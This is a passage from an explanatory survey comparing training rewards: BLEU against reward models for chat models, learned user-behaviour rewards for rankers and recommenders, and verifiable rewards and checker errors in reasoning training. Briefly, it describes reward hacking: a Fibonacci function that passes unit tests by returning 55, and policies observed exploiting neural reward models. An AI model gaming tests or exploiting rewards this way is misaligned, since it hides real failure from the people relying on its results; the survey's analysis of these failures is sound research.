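The paper first uses about 900 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. With five references per question, written by other language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. A reward model with eight billion parameters agreed 76.7% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time. For a larger reward model, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its analysis, without explaining the difference. Either figure is close to BLEU's, at most 3.4 percentage points higher.

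These rates are much higher than the 57% for ROUGE on Reddit summaries, but the comparisons were easier. Chatbot Arena usually shows answers from two different models, and one may be far better than the other. Stiennon and colleagues deliberately compared texts from the same model. GRPO requires a metric to rank eight answers from one model, and a metric that reliably scores the stronger of two chatbots higher can still do this poorly.

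Chang and colleagues therefore tested BLEU as a training reward too. They trained each starting model with GRPO on the same 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and changed only the reward. The starting models were two sizes of Qwen2.5 with no official chat training, and a Llama 3.1 model that had only been trained to imitate 50,000 reference answers. They smoothed BLEU so that an answer without a four-word match wouldn't automatically score zero.

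GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, then judged the answers to questions from four benchmarks. The table gives the average scores out of 100, including those of models that imitated the references for the same 5,000 prompts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
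| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The random reward barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so the gain from the BLEU reward must come largely from the scores themselves. On this point, the experiment is more convincing than many of those on mathematics.

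On the smaller Qwen model, the reward model beat BLEU on all four benchmarks. On the larger one, its overall lead came entirely from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. It scored 76.8 there against BLEU's 70.8, while BLEU was slightly ahead on the average of the other three benchmarks. When Chang and colleagues used only 1,000 prompts, the order reversed, with 45.3 for BLEU and 44.1 for the reward model. A difference of about one point between the two rewards is therefore too small to interpret.

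### Why BLEU did so well

The BLEU reward's success comes partly from the references it compares outputs with. In this experiment, training the models to imitate the references for as many updates as GRPO gave almost exactly the same score as GRPO with BLEU on Llama and a higher score on both Qwen models. Imitation also needs no sampling, so each update should take less computation.

The references also came from better sources than those in the older summarisation data. In the CNN and Daily Mail collection, the reference summaries are highlights from the news sites, often written for someone who has already read the headline. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. In the pool from which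 Chang and colleagues drew their prompts, people had written 45% of the references, and language models such as ChatGPT had written the rest. As with a language-model judge, matching such models' answers probably passes on some human preferences indirectly. The result is therefore weak evidence that training can do without preference data, but it suggests that a project can get the benefits of that data from a model that someone else has already trained.

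References from a stronger model did not always produce a better policy. Chang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on 1,000 prompts with references from different sources. Its average score was 45.3 with the original mixture of references, 42.4 with references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 41.9 with those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models available, it scored only 34.6, almost the same as before training.

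Length is a likely reason for Gemini's result. On the Chatbot Arena questions, Gemini's references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers compared with them, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. These ratios give a BLEU brevity penalty of $e^{1-4.5}\approx0.03$ for Gemini and $e^{1-1.6}\approx0.55$ for Claude. Gemini's references for the training prompts averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training. Longer outputs would have increased its reward, almost regardless of their content.

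The choice of prompts mattered more than most changes of reference. The main experiment used the prompts on which the starting model's answers scored lowest on BLEU. In tests with 1,000 prompts on the larger Qwen model, these hard prompts gave an average of 45.3, random prompts 40.7 and the easiest prompts 33.4, which is below the starting score. To check whether choosing prompts by BLEU had put the reward model at a disadvantage, Chang and colleagues also chose prompts with low reward-model scores. Training the larger Qwen model with the reward model on these prompts gave 45.8, almost the same as with the prompts chosen by BLEU. But they didn't test the reward model with random prompts, so training with a reward model may depend less on this selection than training with BLEU does.

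The starting models offer a related explanation. Before training, the larger Qwen model sometimes didn't answer the question. Asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced text about fruit baskets, some Korean and a piece of Python code. Such an answer shares few phrases with any sensible reference, so BLEU easily distinguishes it from a relevant one. Older policies for translation and summarisation already produced text on the right subject, so their rewards had to detect finer differences. Llama had already been trained to imitate 50,000 reference answers, which may also be why it improved so little under either reward.

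The developers' own chat versions scored 6 to 8 points higher than the BLEU-trained models. Companies use far more data and several stages of training, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward. It is still unclear whether BLEU would work as well as a reward model once the policy can already answer questions competently. The results on Reddit summaries suggest that an overlap-based metric may stop being useful at about that stage.

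### Model judges and human readers

A language model used as a judge could favour one reward's style for reasons that people don't share, and the two rewards did produce different styles. When the larger Qwen model was trained on the reward model, 91% of its answers used formatting such as headings and bold type, compared with 71% when it was trained on BLEU. Many answers from the reward-model version began with "Sure!". Many from the BLEU version began with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references begin that way. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a habit from Qwen's earlier training.

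They also asked two people to compare 120 pairs of answers after removing these openers. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model-trained model's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both readers were co-authors of the paper, but they hadn't seen any of the outputs before and didn't know which model had written which answer. Their judgements suggest that the BLEU-trained model's benchmark scores weren't merely a quirk of GPT-4.1-mini, but there are too few of them to rule out a moderate difference either way.

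The strongest result in BLEU's favour concerns factual claims. An automatic checker extracted claims from the larger Qwen model's answers and searched the web for support:

| Questions | Supported claims, BLEU | Supported claims, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 63.9% | 56.0% |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 84.9% | 81.6% |
| AskHistorians (history) | 49.4% | 45.0% |

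A reference can help here because it contains the right names and dates, while a reward model must score them using only its training. But the checker made obvious mistakes. In one answer about the world's oldest living person, it accepted that Kane Tanaka held that title but rejected that she was still alive. It also accepted that she "lived through the Great Depression" but rejected that she "has lived through the Great Depression". Because of such errors, the difference of about three points on LongFact is weak evidence, though the difference on FreshQA is harder to dismiss.

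BLEU may also have benefited from a short training run, since each model made a single pass through 5,000 prompts, in small steps. Optimising for ROUGE, too, had improved the Reddit summaries before over-optimisation set in, so a short run may end before the weaknesses of an overlap metric begin to matter.

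## Are rankings better when their reward was learned from users?

*RewardRank* (Bhatt, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of learned and metric rewards for rankers. Its ranker, trained on a model of user behaviour, did better than rankers trained on ranking metrics. However, a ranker trained by policy gradient on the same kind of learned reward did worse than both. The evidence comes from simulated users and relevance labels, not from a live service.

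### What user logs contain

Stiennon's labellers saw two summaries and chose one. Users of a search engine or a shop normally see a single ranking, so the operator has to infer their preferences from clicks, purchases or watch time. These records cover only the rankings that users saw. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of five laptop bags, which can be ranked in 120 ways. If the shop has shown three of those rankings, it has no direct evidence about the other 117.

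Clicks also depend on a result's position. In the click model that Bhatt and colleagues use for Baidu, a Chinese search engine, everyone looks at the first result, 67% look at the second, 29% at the fourth and 12% at the eighth. This position bias can reinforce itself, because a document near the top collects more clicks and a ranker trained on raw clicks then keeps it there.

The usual correction assumes that users click a result if and only if they look at it and find it relevant. Inverse propensity weighting then divides each click by the propensity, which is the probability that the user looked at that position.

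Suppose 1,000 users see document A in first place and document B in fourth. A is relevant to 50% of them and B to 80%. A gets 500 clicks, while B gets only $1{,}000\times0.293\times0.8\approx234$, so raw clicks favour the less relevant document. Dividing B's clicks by 0.293 gives about 800, the number of users who would have found it relevant, while A's count stays at 500.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because each click on B counts as 3.4 clicks. To estimate B's relevance as precisely as if everyone had looked at it, the operator needs about 13 times as many users. The operator also has to estimate the propensities, for example with an experiment that swaps results and compares their clicks. Weighting can't recover the relevance of a document that nobody could have seen.

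### Clicks inside a ranking metric

A corrected click can replace a judge's label in DCG. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* uses this estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{DCG}}(\sigma)=\sum_{d\ \text{clicked}}\frac{1}{p_d}\cdot\frac{1}{\log_2(1+\sigma(d))}$$

where $\sigma(d)$ is the position of document $d$ in a new ranking and $p_d$ is its propensity in the ranking that the user saw. For a click on B in fourth place, a new ranking earns 3.4 if it puts B first and 2.2 if it puts B second. The formula can score any order of the documents, so a policy can sample rankings and learn from them as it would with a judge's labels.

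The estimate still scores each document separately and adds up the scores. If black laptop bags get the most clicks, it favours a page of nearly identical black bags, although shoppers might buy more from a varied page.

A metric based on user behaviour can also guide development without being the final measure of success. *Unified Ranking Across Retrieval Channels* (2026) describes an online shop's search ranker whose developers selected models by NDCG@8, with labels taken from user behaviour. They measured the effect on the business in a two-week live test in which each variant received 5% of the eligible search traffic.

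### User behaviour as a direct reward

A policy gradient can also use one signal for the whole page, such as whether the user had to rephrase the query. Xu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning To Rank With Coarse-grained Labels*, simulated such page-level rewards on two public search datasets. None of their four reinforcement-learning methods outperformed ordinary training on document labels. This is unsurprising, since one number per page contains much less information than a label for each document. They also used PG-Rank without its baseline, which probably made its gradient noisier than necessary.

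YouTube used a direct reward on a far larger scale. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes training one of the models that shortlist videos for a later ranker. The reward was based on users' actual clicks and watch time over the following 4 to 10 hours, with no reward model to predict them. A recommended video that nobody clicked received a reward of zero.

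REINFORCE needs outputs from the current policy $\pi$, but YouTube's logs contained videos chosen by a mixture of older recommenders, $\beta$. Weighting each logged video $a$ by the ratio of its new and old probabilities, as PPO does with its own recent samples, corrects for this. For a single recommendation in user state $s$ with reward $R$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\left[\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

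YouTube's old and new policies could differ much more than PPO's. The logs didn't record $\beta$, so the researchers trained an extra output layer to estimate it.

In their simulation, ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old recommender picks the item with reward $i$ with probability $(11-i)/55$, so it favours the worst. Without the correction, the new policy converges to probabilities proportional to reward times old frequency. It picks the best item only 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst, and its average reward rises from 4 to 5.5 (calculated here). With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time, for a reward of 10.

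The recommender shows several videos at once, however, so putting all the probability on one is wasteful. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced $\pi$ in the gradient with the probability that a video appears at least once in $K$ draws, $1-(1-\pi)^K$. This multiplies each update by

$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}$$

With $K=16$, the multiplier is nearly 16 for a video with a probability of 0.1%, but only 0.56 for one at 20%. Once a video is likely to make the list, training mostly stops raising its probability, which leaves room for others. If two items have rewards of 10 and 9 and the rest have 1, the best policy for $K=2$ gives them probabilities of about 53% and 47% (calculated here). The derivation assumes that a user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's reward doesn't depend on the others shown.

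Chen and colleagues tested the changes on live traffic:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding data from randomised recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Adding the off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Switching to the top-16 correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the limit on the weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | – |

The last row shows the danger of large weights. A few logged videos that happened to earn a high reward can dominate training when the old recommenders rarely chose them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improvement became the control for the next, so the gains can't be added together. The experiments are good evidence for the corrections, but both sides of every test used the same reward function, so the experiments don't compare a reward based on user behaviour with NDCG.

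A 2026 experiment on music recommendation compared REINFORCE with supervised training. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, gave 1 point for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of a track that the user played. They kept up to ten probability ratios for successive tracks, where Chen and colleagues had kept one. To estimate how each policy would perform, they combined reweighted logs with a model of user feedback:

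| Training | Estimated reward per session |
|---|---|
| Predicting every recommended track in the logs | 0.605 |
| Predicting only tracks that users liked or played in full | 0.618 |
| REINFORCE without off-policy correction | 0.613 |
| REINFORCE with one probability ratio | 0.625 |
| REINFORCE with up to ten ratios | 0.631 |

Without the correction, REINFORCE was no better than imitating the successful recommendations in the logs. Even the best version's lead depends on how it is estimated. It scored 0.540 when estimated with the feedback model alone, against 0.538 for imitation. It scored 1.47 when estimated with the reweighted logs alone, which is implausibly far above the 0.59 average of users' actual sessions. Matveev and colleagues ran no live test, so it is unclear whether listeners would notice a difference.

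### A model that scores whole rankings

RewardRank trains a reward model on the logs to predict, from the query and the items in the order shown, whether the user will click or buy anything. The model can learn that two similar bags sell better when they are placed apart on the page, which a reward summed over separate documents can't represent. It can also learn from pages where nobody bought anything. An additional output predicts the feedback on each item.

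Bhatt and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained a ranker to raise its score. They didn't use a policy gradient. They replaced sorting with SoftSort, a smooth approximation that fills each position with a blend of items. If $s_\ell$ is the score of item $\ell$ and $s_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th highest score, the share of item $\ell$ in position $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{-|s_\ell-s_{(k)}|/\tau}}{\sum_{m}e^{-|s_m-s_{(k)}|/\tau}}$$

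If three items have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and $\tau=0.5$, as in the main experiments, the top position contains 87% of the first item, 12% of the second and 2% of the third. The reward model receives an average of the items' numerical representations, weighted by these percentages. A small change in any item's score slightly changes this average, so the gradient can pass through the reward model to every score. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the blend approaches the real ranking. At larger values, the reward model has to score mixtures that no user ever saw, and its predictions for them may be inaccurate.

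To limit the damage from poor predictions, they also gave each training example a weight:

$$w=1-\lambda\,|u-\hat u|$$

where $u$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, $\hat u$ is the predicted probability for the ranking shown, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. If the model predicted a 90% chance of a click and none came, the example counts for only 0.37. But clicks are partly chance. An example with a correct prediction of 50% always gets a weight of 0.65, whatever the user does, so the rule penalises unpredictable users as well as bad predictions.

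### Simulated users and real clicks

Bhatt and colleagues compared this ranker with two others that used a learned reward and with several trained on individual clicks or purchases. The clearest comparison is with PiRank, which also relaxes sorting but optimises a smooth version of NDCG. The table gives the probability of at least one simulated click or purchase, and the DCG@5 after training on real clicks from Baidu:

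| Training | Simulated clicks | Simulated purchases | DCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (order in the data) | 0.475 | 0.497 | – |
| LambdaRank | 0.524 | 0.523 | 5.45 |
| PiRank | 0.525 | 0.528 | 5.23 |
| Learned reward, policy gradient | 0.501 | 0.489 | 5.09 |
| Learned reward, comparison of swapped pairs | 0.462 | 0.471 | 5.01 |
| Learned reward, SoftSort (RewardRank) | 0.536 | 0.561 | 5.83 |

On simulated clicks, RewardRank scored 0.011 higher than PiRank, which also relaxes the sort but uses a different reward. With a learned reward, replacing the policy gradient with SoftSort added 0.035. RewardRank's example weights explain little of this gap, since it still scored 0.533 without them. The choice of optimiser therefore mattered more than the choice of reward. Bhatt and colleagues didn't report a policy gradient trained on NDCG in the same test, so it is unknown whether the learned reward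 helped or hurt policy-gradient training.

Noise is a likely cause of the policy gradient's low score. The score rose from 0.481 with 1 sampled ranking per query to 0.495 with 5 and 0.501 with 10, and plain REINFORCE needed about 1,000 in Oosterhuis's experiments. More samples might have closed some of the gap, but training with 10 already took 16 hours, compared with 7 for RewardRank. PL-Rank doesn't apply here, because the reward model scores the page as a whole. A bad starting point can't explain the low score, because the policy gradient reached only 0.503 when it started from the PiRank ranker, so the training made a good ranker worse.

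SoftSort needs a reward that the training program can differentiate. A neural reward model provides one, but a live user's purchase or a commercial language model's evaluation doesn't. A policy gradient can use all three of these as rewards.

### How far to trust the gains

The click simulator multiplies the probability that a user looks at a position by the item's relevance, so the best possible ranking sorts the items by relevance and scores 0.553. The test therefore can't measure any benefit from variety, which was a main reason for scoring whole rankings. RewardRank may have gained part of its lead by handling position bias better. Its reward model was given each item's position, while the metric-trained rankers learned from the simulated clicks, apparently without propensity weighting. Without the extra output for individual items, RewardRank's score fell to 0.528, only 0.003 above PiRank's.

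The simulated shopper was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial language model prompted to be frugal and to avoid lists that put items of the same brand or colour together. It produced both the training data and the final verdicts under this prompt, so the result shows that RewardRank learned this shopper's rules. The shopper didn't always follow them. It refused to buy from one list of screen protectors, partly because two products from one brand were at the top. After RewardRank moved them to fifth and sixth place, the shopper noted that the products were still nearly all transparent, but bought one anyway, reasoning that screen protectors should be transparent. The paper is also inconsistent about the purchase rates for the metric-trained rankers, which are 0.500 to 0.513 in its text and 0.521 to 0.528 in its table, though RewardRank leads in both cases.

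The test with real clicks is more convincing because human judges had labelled the test documents for relevance, and no ranker trained on those labels. RewardRank also led on DCG@10, with 8.42 against 8.23 for LambdaRank. But Bhatt and colleagues took the LambdaRank figures from an earlier study, so other differences in training may have contributed. A higher DCG also means that the judges rated the top documents as more relevant, so it doesn't establish that users would click or buy more.

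*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a model that composes a whole page of products. Its developers trained one version with a single reward model and another with several, lowering the score where those models disagreed. The single-model version had the higher predicted sales value but raised sales per user by less in a live test. Errors in the reward model could explain this, although the two versions also used different data for their reward models. Both used learned rewards, so the test doesn't show how well NDCG would have worked as the reward.

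## What changes when the reward checks whether an answer is correct?

A program can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so training on them needs neither a reference text nor a model of human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used such verifiable rewards to raise a language model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). But checkers make mistakes, and rule-based ones reject many correct answers.

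A correctness check scores the answer itself, whereas BLEU and ROUGE score a text's resemblance to a reference. Lambert gives the example of adding the prime numbers below 20. One solution might add them in order, and another might first group them into convenient pairs. The two texts may share few phrases, but both reach 77 and receive a reward of 1. A copy of the first solution with only the final number changed to 78 would get a nearly perfect BLEU score against the original, but the checker would give it 0.

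Lambert was on the team that named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after first planning to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. "Ground truth" suits a mathematics problem with one right answer, but a programming task has many correct solutions, and one that nobody has written before can still pass a test.

### Scoring an answer step by step

A program that checks mathematics answers must first find the final answer, which may follow thousands of words of reasoning. Developers often ask the model to write it inside a LaTeX command that draws a box, so that a simple text search can find it. The program then converts the answer to a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the answer key, as *Checking the Checkers* describes. The test can compare characters, allow a small numerical difference, or compare algebraic expressions.

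*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a problem about seven islands, each of which has treasure with probability 1/5. The question is how likely it is that exactly four have treasure, and the answer key contains the fraction 448/15625. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 0.028672, which is exactly the same number. Suppose that the reward gives one point for format and one for accuracy:

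1. The response puts its reasoning and its answer between the required markers, so it earns the format point.
2. The program searches for the box and extracts "0.028672".
3. A program that compares characters finds that this differs from "448/15625" and gives no accuracy point, for a total of 1. A program that compares numbers divides 448 by 15625, finds that the values are equal and gives the point, for a total of 2.

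The choice of comparison changes what the policy learns. Suppose GRPO samples four responses in the right format: one with the fraction, one with the decimal and two with wrong answers. The numerical comparison gives both correct responses an advantage of $+1$ and both wrong ones $-1$. The character comparison gives the fraction $+1.73$ and the other three $-0.58$, so training discourages the correct decimal as strongly as the wrong answers.

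### Unit tests and instruction checks

Developers check a program by running it on inputs for which they know the right output. In Lambert's example, a function must return the $n$-th Fibonacci number, and three tests check that it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that returns $n$ passes the first two tests. Its reward is 0 if every test must pass, and 2/3 if the reward is the share of tests passed.

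In practice, the tests define what counts as correct. A function that returns 55 for every input above 1 passes all three tests, although it is wrong for almost every number. More tests would catch it, but they can also check for something the task didn't mention. Lambert's own solution is correct but slow, because it calculates the same values repeatedly. It would need about 40 billion function calls for the 50th Fibonacci number, so it would fail a test with a time limit.

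Some instructions are also easy to check. Training for Tülu 3, a family of open language models, combined ordinary prompts with constraints, such as a word limit, and used a checking function for each type of constraint. This kind of reward covers only the constraint, so a dull or false reply of 90 words still satisfies a limit of 100.

### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeekMath*, from early 2024, used a neural reward model for GRPO, trained on solutions that a rule had judged by their final answers. The model therefore learned to predict correctness rather than human preferences. GRPO training on about 144,000 questions raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH problems.

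In a separate comparison, GRPO with the reward model beat a method that used the rule directly and trained only on correct answers. GRPO also made bad answers less likely, which the other method didn't, so the result doesn't show that the reward model was better than the rule. DeepSeekMath also expresses caution about learned judgements, noting that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated collection of mathematical reasoning steps, were wrong.

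*Tulu 3* (2024) dropped the reward model from the reward. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned 0. The training data contained 7,473 GSM8K problems, 7,500 MATH problems and 14,973 prompts with constraints. The researchers used PPO and began with models that they had already trained on preference comparisons. The table gives some of the results, out of 100:

| Test | 8B model, before → after | 70B model, before → after |
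|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 |
| IFEval (instruction constraints) | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 |
| Average of 12 scores | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 |

These gains are modest, and the researchers picked the final 8B version by its scores on MATH and IFEval, which may have inflated both slightly. Both models lost a little on safety, which the reward didn't measure.

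The researchers also tried adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward. They trained on GSM8K with six strengths of KL penalty. The verifiable reward alone gave better GSM8K results, while adding the score made the average over all benchmarks noisier. This is plausible for school arithmetic, where a reward model trained on general preferences mostly separates equally correct answers by style. We can learn little from the experiment about tasks where style matters. Preference data was still useful for training the critic, because PPO worked best when the critic started as a copy of a general reward model.

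To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model that had only learned to predict text, without first training it on worked solutions. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, the American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers was used as the final answer. AIME 2024 took place almost a year before the model's release, so memorised answers may have contributed to these scores.

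The DeepSeek researchers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining a reward model to keep up would take a lot of compute and complicate the process. R1-Zero's results show that a large improvement is possible without a neural reward model, but not how well one would have done. The much smaller gain in DeepSeekMath can't be used to estimate this, because that experiment used a smaller model and far less training.

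R1-Zero, which was trained with a reward for correct answers, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, which made the solutions more readable but slightly lowered performance. They also used reward models for general questions in the final stage of training.

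### Reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1

Lambert lists more than twenty technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. The order of the stages varies, but developers typically combine imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and they still use a lot of preference training. Mistral's Magistral, however, relied on reinforcement learning alone, while K2-V2, from December 2025, used only imitation after pretraining. MiMo-V2-Flash, also from December 2025, used large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks in which the model acts over several steps.

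Training runs have also become much longer. The final run for Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. That is roughly 50 times the GPU-hours of the run for the 70B version of Tülu 3, which took 60 hours on 48 GPUs.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) write that verifiable rewards are central to most recent progress on reasoning benchmarks. They note that nearly all the evidence comes from models with at least 1.5 billion parameters and from tasks with a clear right answer.

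### Partial credit for a small search agent

Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Each training question required two to four linked facts. They used GRPO with five responses per question and compared three rewards. Exact match gives 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token-F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

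$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer}+\text{words in reference}}$$

The third reward is token-F1 with a floor, which gives 0.1 to an answer that is in the right format but shares no words with the reference.

Suppose that the reference answer is "King George III". The table gives the rewards for five responses, with the GRPO advantages in brackets:

| Response | Exact match | Token-F1 | Token-F1 with floor |
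|---|---|---|---|
| George III | 0 (0) | 0.80 (+1.40) | 0.80 (+1.41) |
| King George IV | 0 (0) | 0.67 (+1.03) | 0.67 (+1.01) |
| Napoleon | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0.10 (−0.70) |
| Queen Victoria | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0.10 (−0.70) |
| No answer | 0 (0) | 0 (−0.81) | 0 (−1.01) |

The policy learns nothing from exact match here because all five rewards are equal. Token-F1 makes the first answer more likely, but it also strongly reinforces the answer that names the wrong king. The reward with the floor discourages a missing answer more than a wrong one.

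The researchers trained models on each reward with three random seeds and tested them on 51,713 questions from seven collections. The table shows the average share of exact matches for the best version from the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token-F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
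| Token-F1 with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Training with exact match as the reward gave the worst results with every seed, even though exact match was also the test metric. Token-F1 measures overlap with a reference, as ROUGE does, so in this experiment rewarding overlap led to correct answers more often than rewarding correctness did.

This evidence is limited, however. If the three rewards were equally good, the probability that exact match would come last all three times is 1/27, or about 4%, and the probability that any single reward would do so is 11%. Jayadas and colleagues also used scores on the test questions to pick the best version of each model. When they trained for longer with seed 44, exact match reached 0.318, overtaking token-F1 with the floor (0.309) but not plain token-F1 (0.352), so its lower scores may partly reflect slower improvement early in training.

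Tied rewards are the likely explanation. Early in training, fewer than 5% of the responses were exact matches. If all the questions were equally hard, about 79% of the groups of five would then contain no correct answer, and the share would be higher if difficulty varied. The researchers didn't record how often ties occurred, but exact match produced the smallest gradients for all three seeds, which fits this explanation.

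The models trained on exact match also more often failed to finish. On questions that needed several facts, they gave no final answer 22.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for token-F1 and 5.0% with the floor. Among responses that finished after two searches, those from the exact-match models were the most accurate. Exact match gives no credit for finishing with a wrong answer, while token-F1 often gives some.

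Other studies of search agents disagree about partial credit. Jayadas and colleagues cite an experiment with a 7B model in which token-F1 also did better, and another with models of 3B and above in which it did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. In the second experiment, token-F1 overtook exact match only after the researchers added a penalty. Verma also reports that a search agent trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one trained on several rewards didn't. The trigger for this collapse is still unknown.

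Partial credit also makes training curves harder to interpret. With seed 44, the reward with the floor reached the highest value of the three (0.358) but the lowest rate of exact matches during training (20.5%), because it gives credit for well-formatted wrong answers.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

Because GRPO learns nothing from ties, a reward of 0 or 1 helps only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of such a mixed group among $G$ answers is

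$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With groups of 16 answers, as in R1-Zero, the chance that a group is mixed, with both correct and incorrect answers, is 15% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, nearly 100% at 50%, and 56% at 95%. The average success rate on a dataset can hide how difficult the individual problems are. If a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, its average is 50%, but no group is mixed.

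Developers therefore often filter problems by difficulty. They need to update the selection during training, because problems that were once informative become too easy. A model that already solves nearly all the problems in a set has little left to learn from them. The Tülu 3 paper suggests this is why its 70B model, which already solved 93.5% of the GSM8K problems, didn't improve on them.

Reward training can also fail completely. Verma's runs on real software repairs eventually became stable, but a 14-billion-parameter model still didn't learn to solve the tasks, and he switched to teaching it with a stronger model. Partial credit can help in such cases only if some failed attempts are closer to a solution than others and the tests detect this. In Lambert's Fibonacci example, returning $n$ earns 2/3 but barely brings the model closer to a working function.

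### Correct answers that checkers reject

Lambert contrasts the subjective judgements a reward model must make with verification functions that return definitive scores. A verification function avoids one source of reward-model error because it has no parameters fitted to inconsistent human choices. However, it can still score an answer incorrectly, and it will repeat that error every time it checks the same answer.

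*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three widely used rule-based mathematics checkers. Answers they accepted were almost certainly correct, but on Skywork-OR1, a collection of difficult problems, their recall fell to 0.78, so they rejected 22% of correct answers. Recall was also lower for stronger models, averaging 0.92 for two that write long solutions, apparently because stronger models solve complex problems whose answers are harder to compare. A checker may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

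A language model can check answers more flexibly than rules can, but it makes different mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compared the two on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 MATH problems. The rules rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The language-model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including one where Qwen had changed the signs in the sum it was supposed to calculate. These results are for only one judge, and a stronger one might do much better.

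Unit tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real projects that people had reviewed for quality when OpenAI created it. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases. In 35.5% of cases, the tests required particular implementation details and rejected programs that worked.

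The 35.5% comes to about 49 problems, or 10% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too. Both are evaluation sets, but a training reward built from similar tests could have the same flaws, and few training sets get as much expert attention.

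### What checker errors do to training

Suppose that a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for a correct answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. The difference between them is

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

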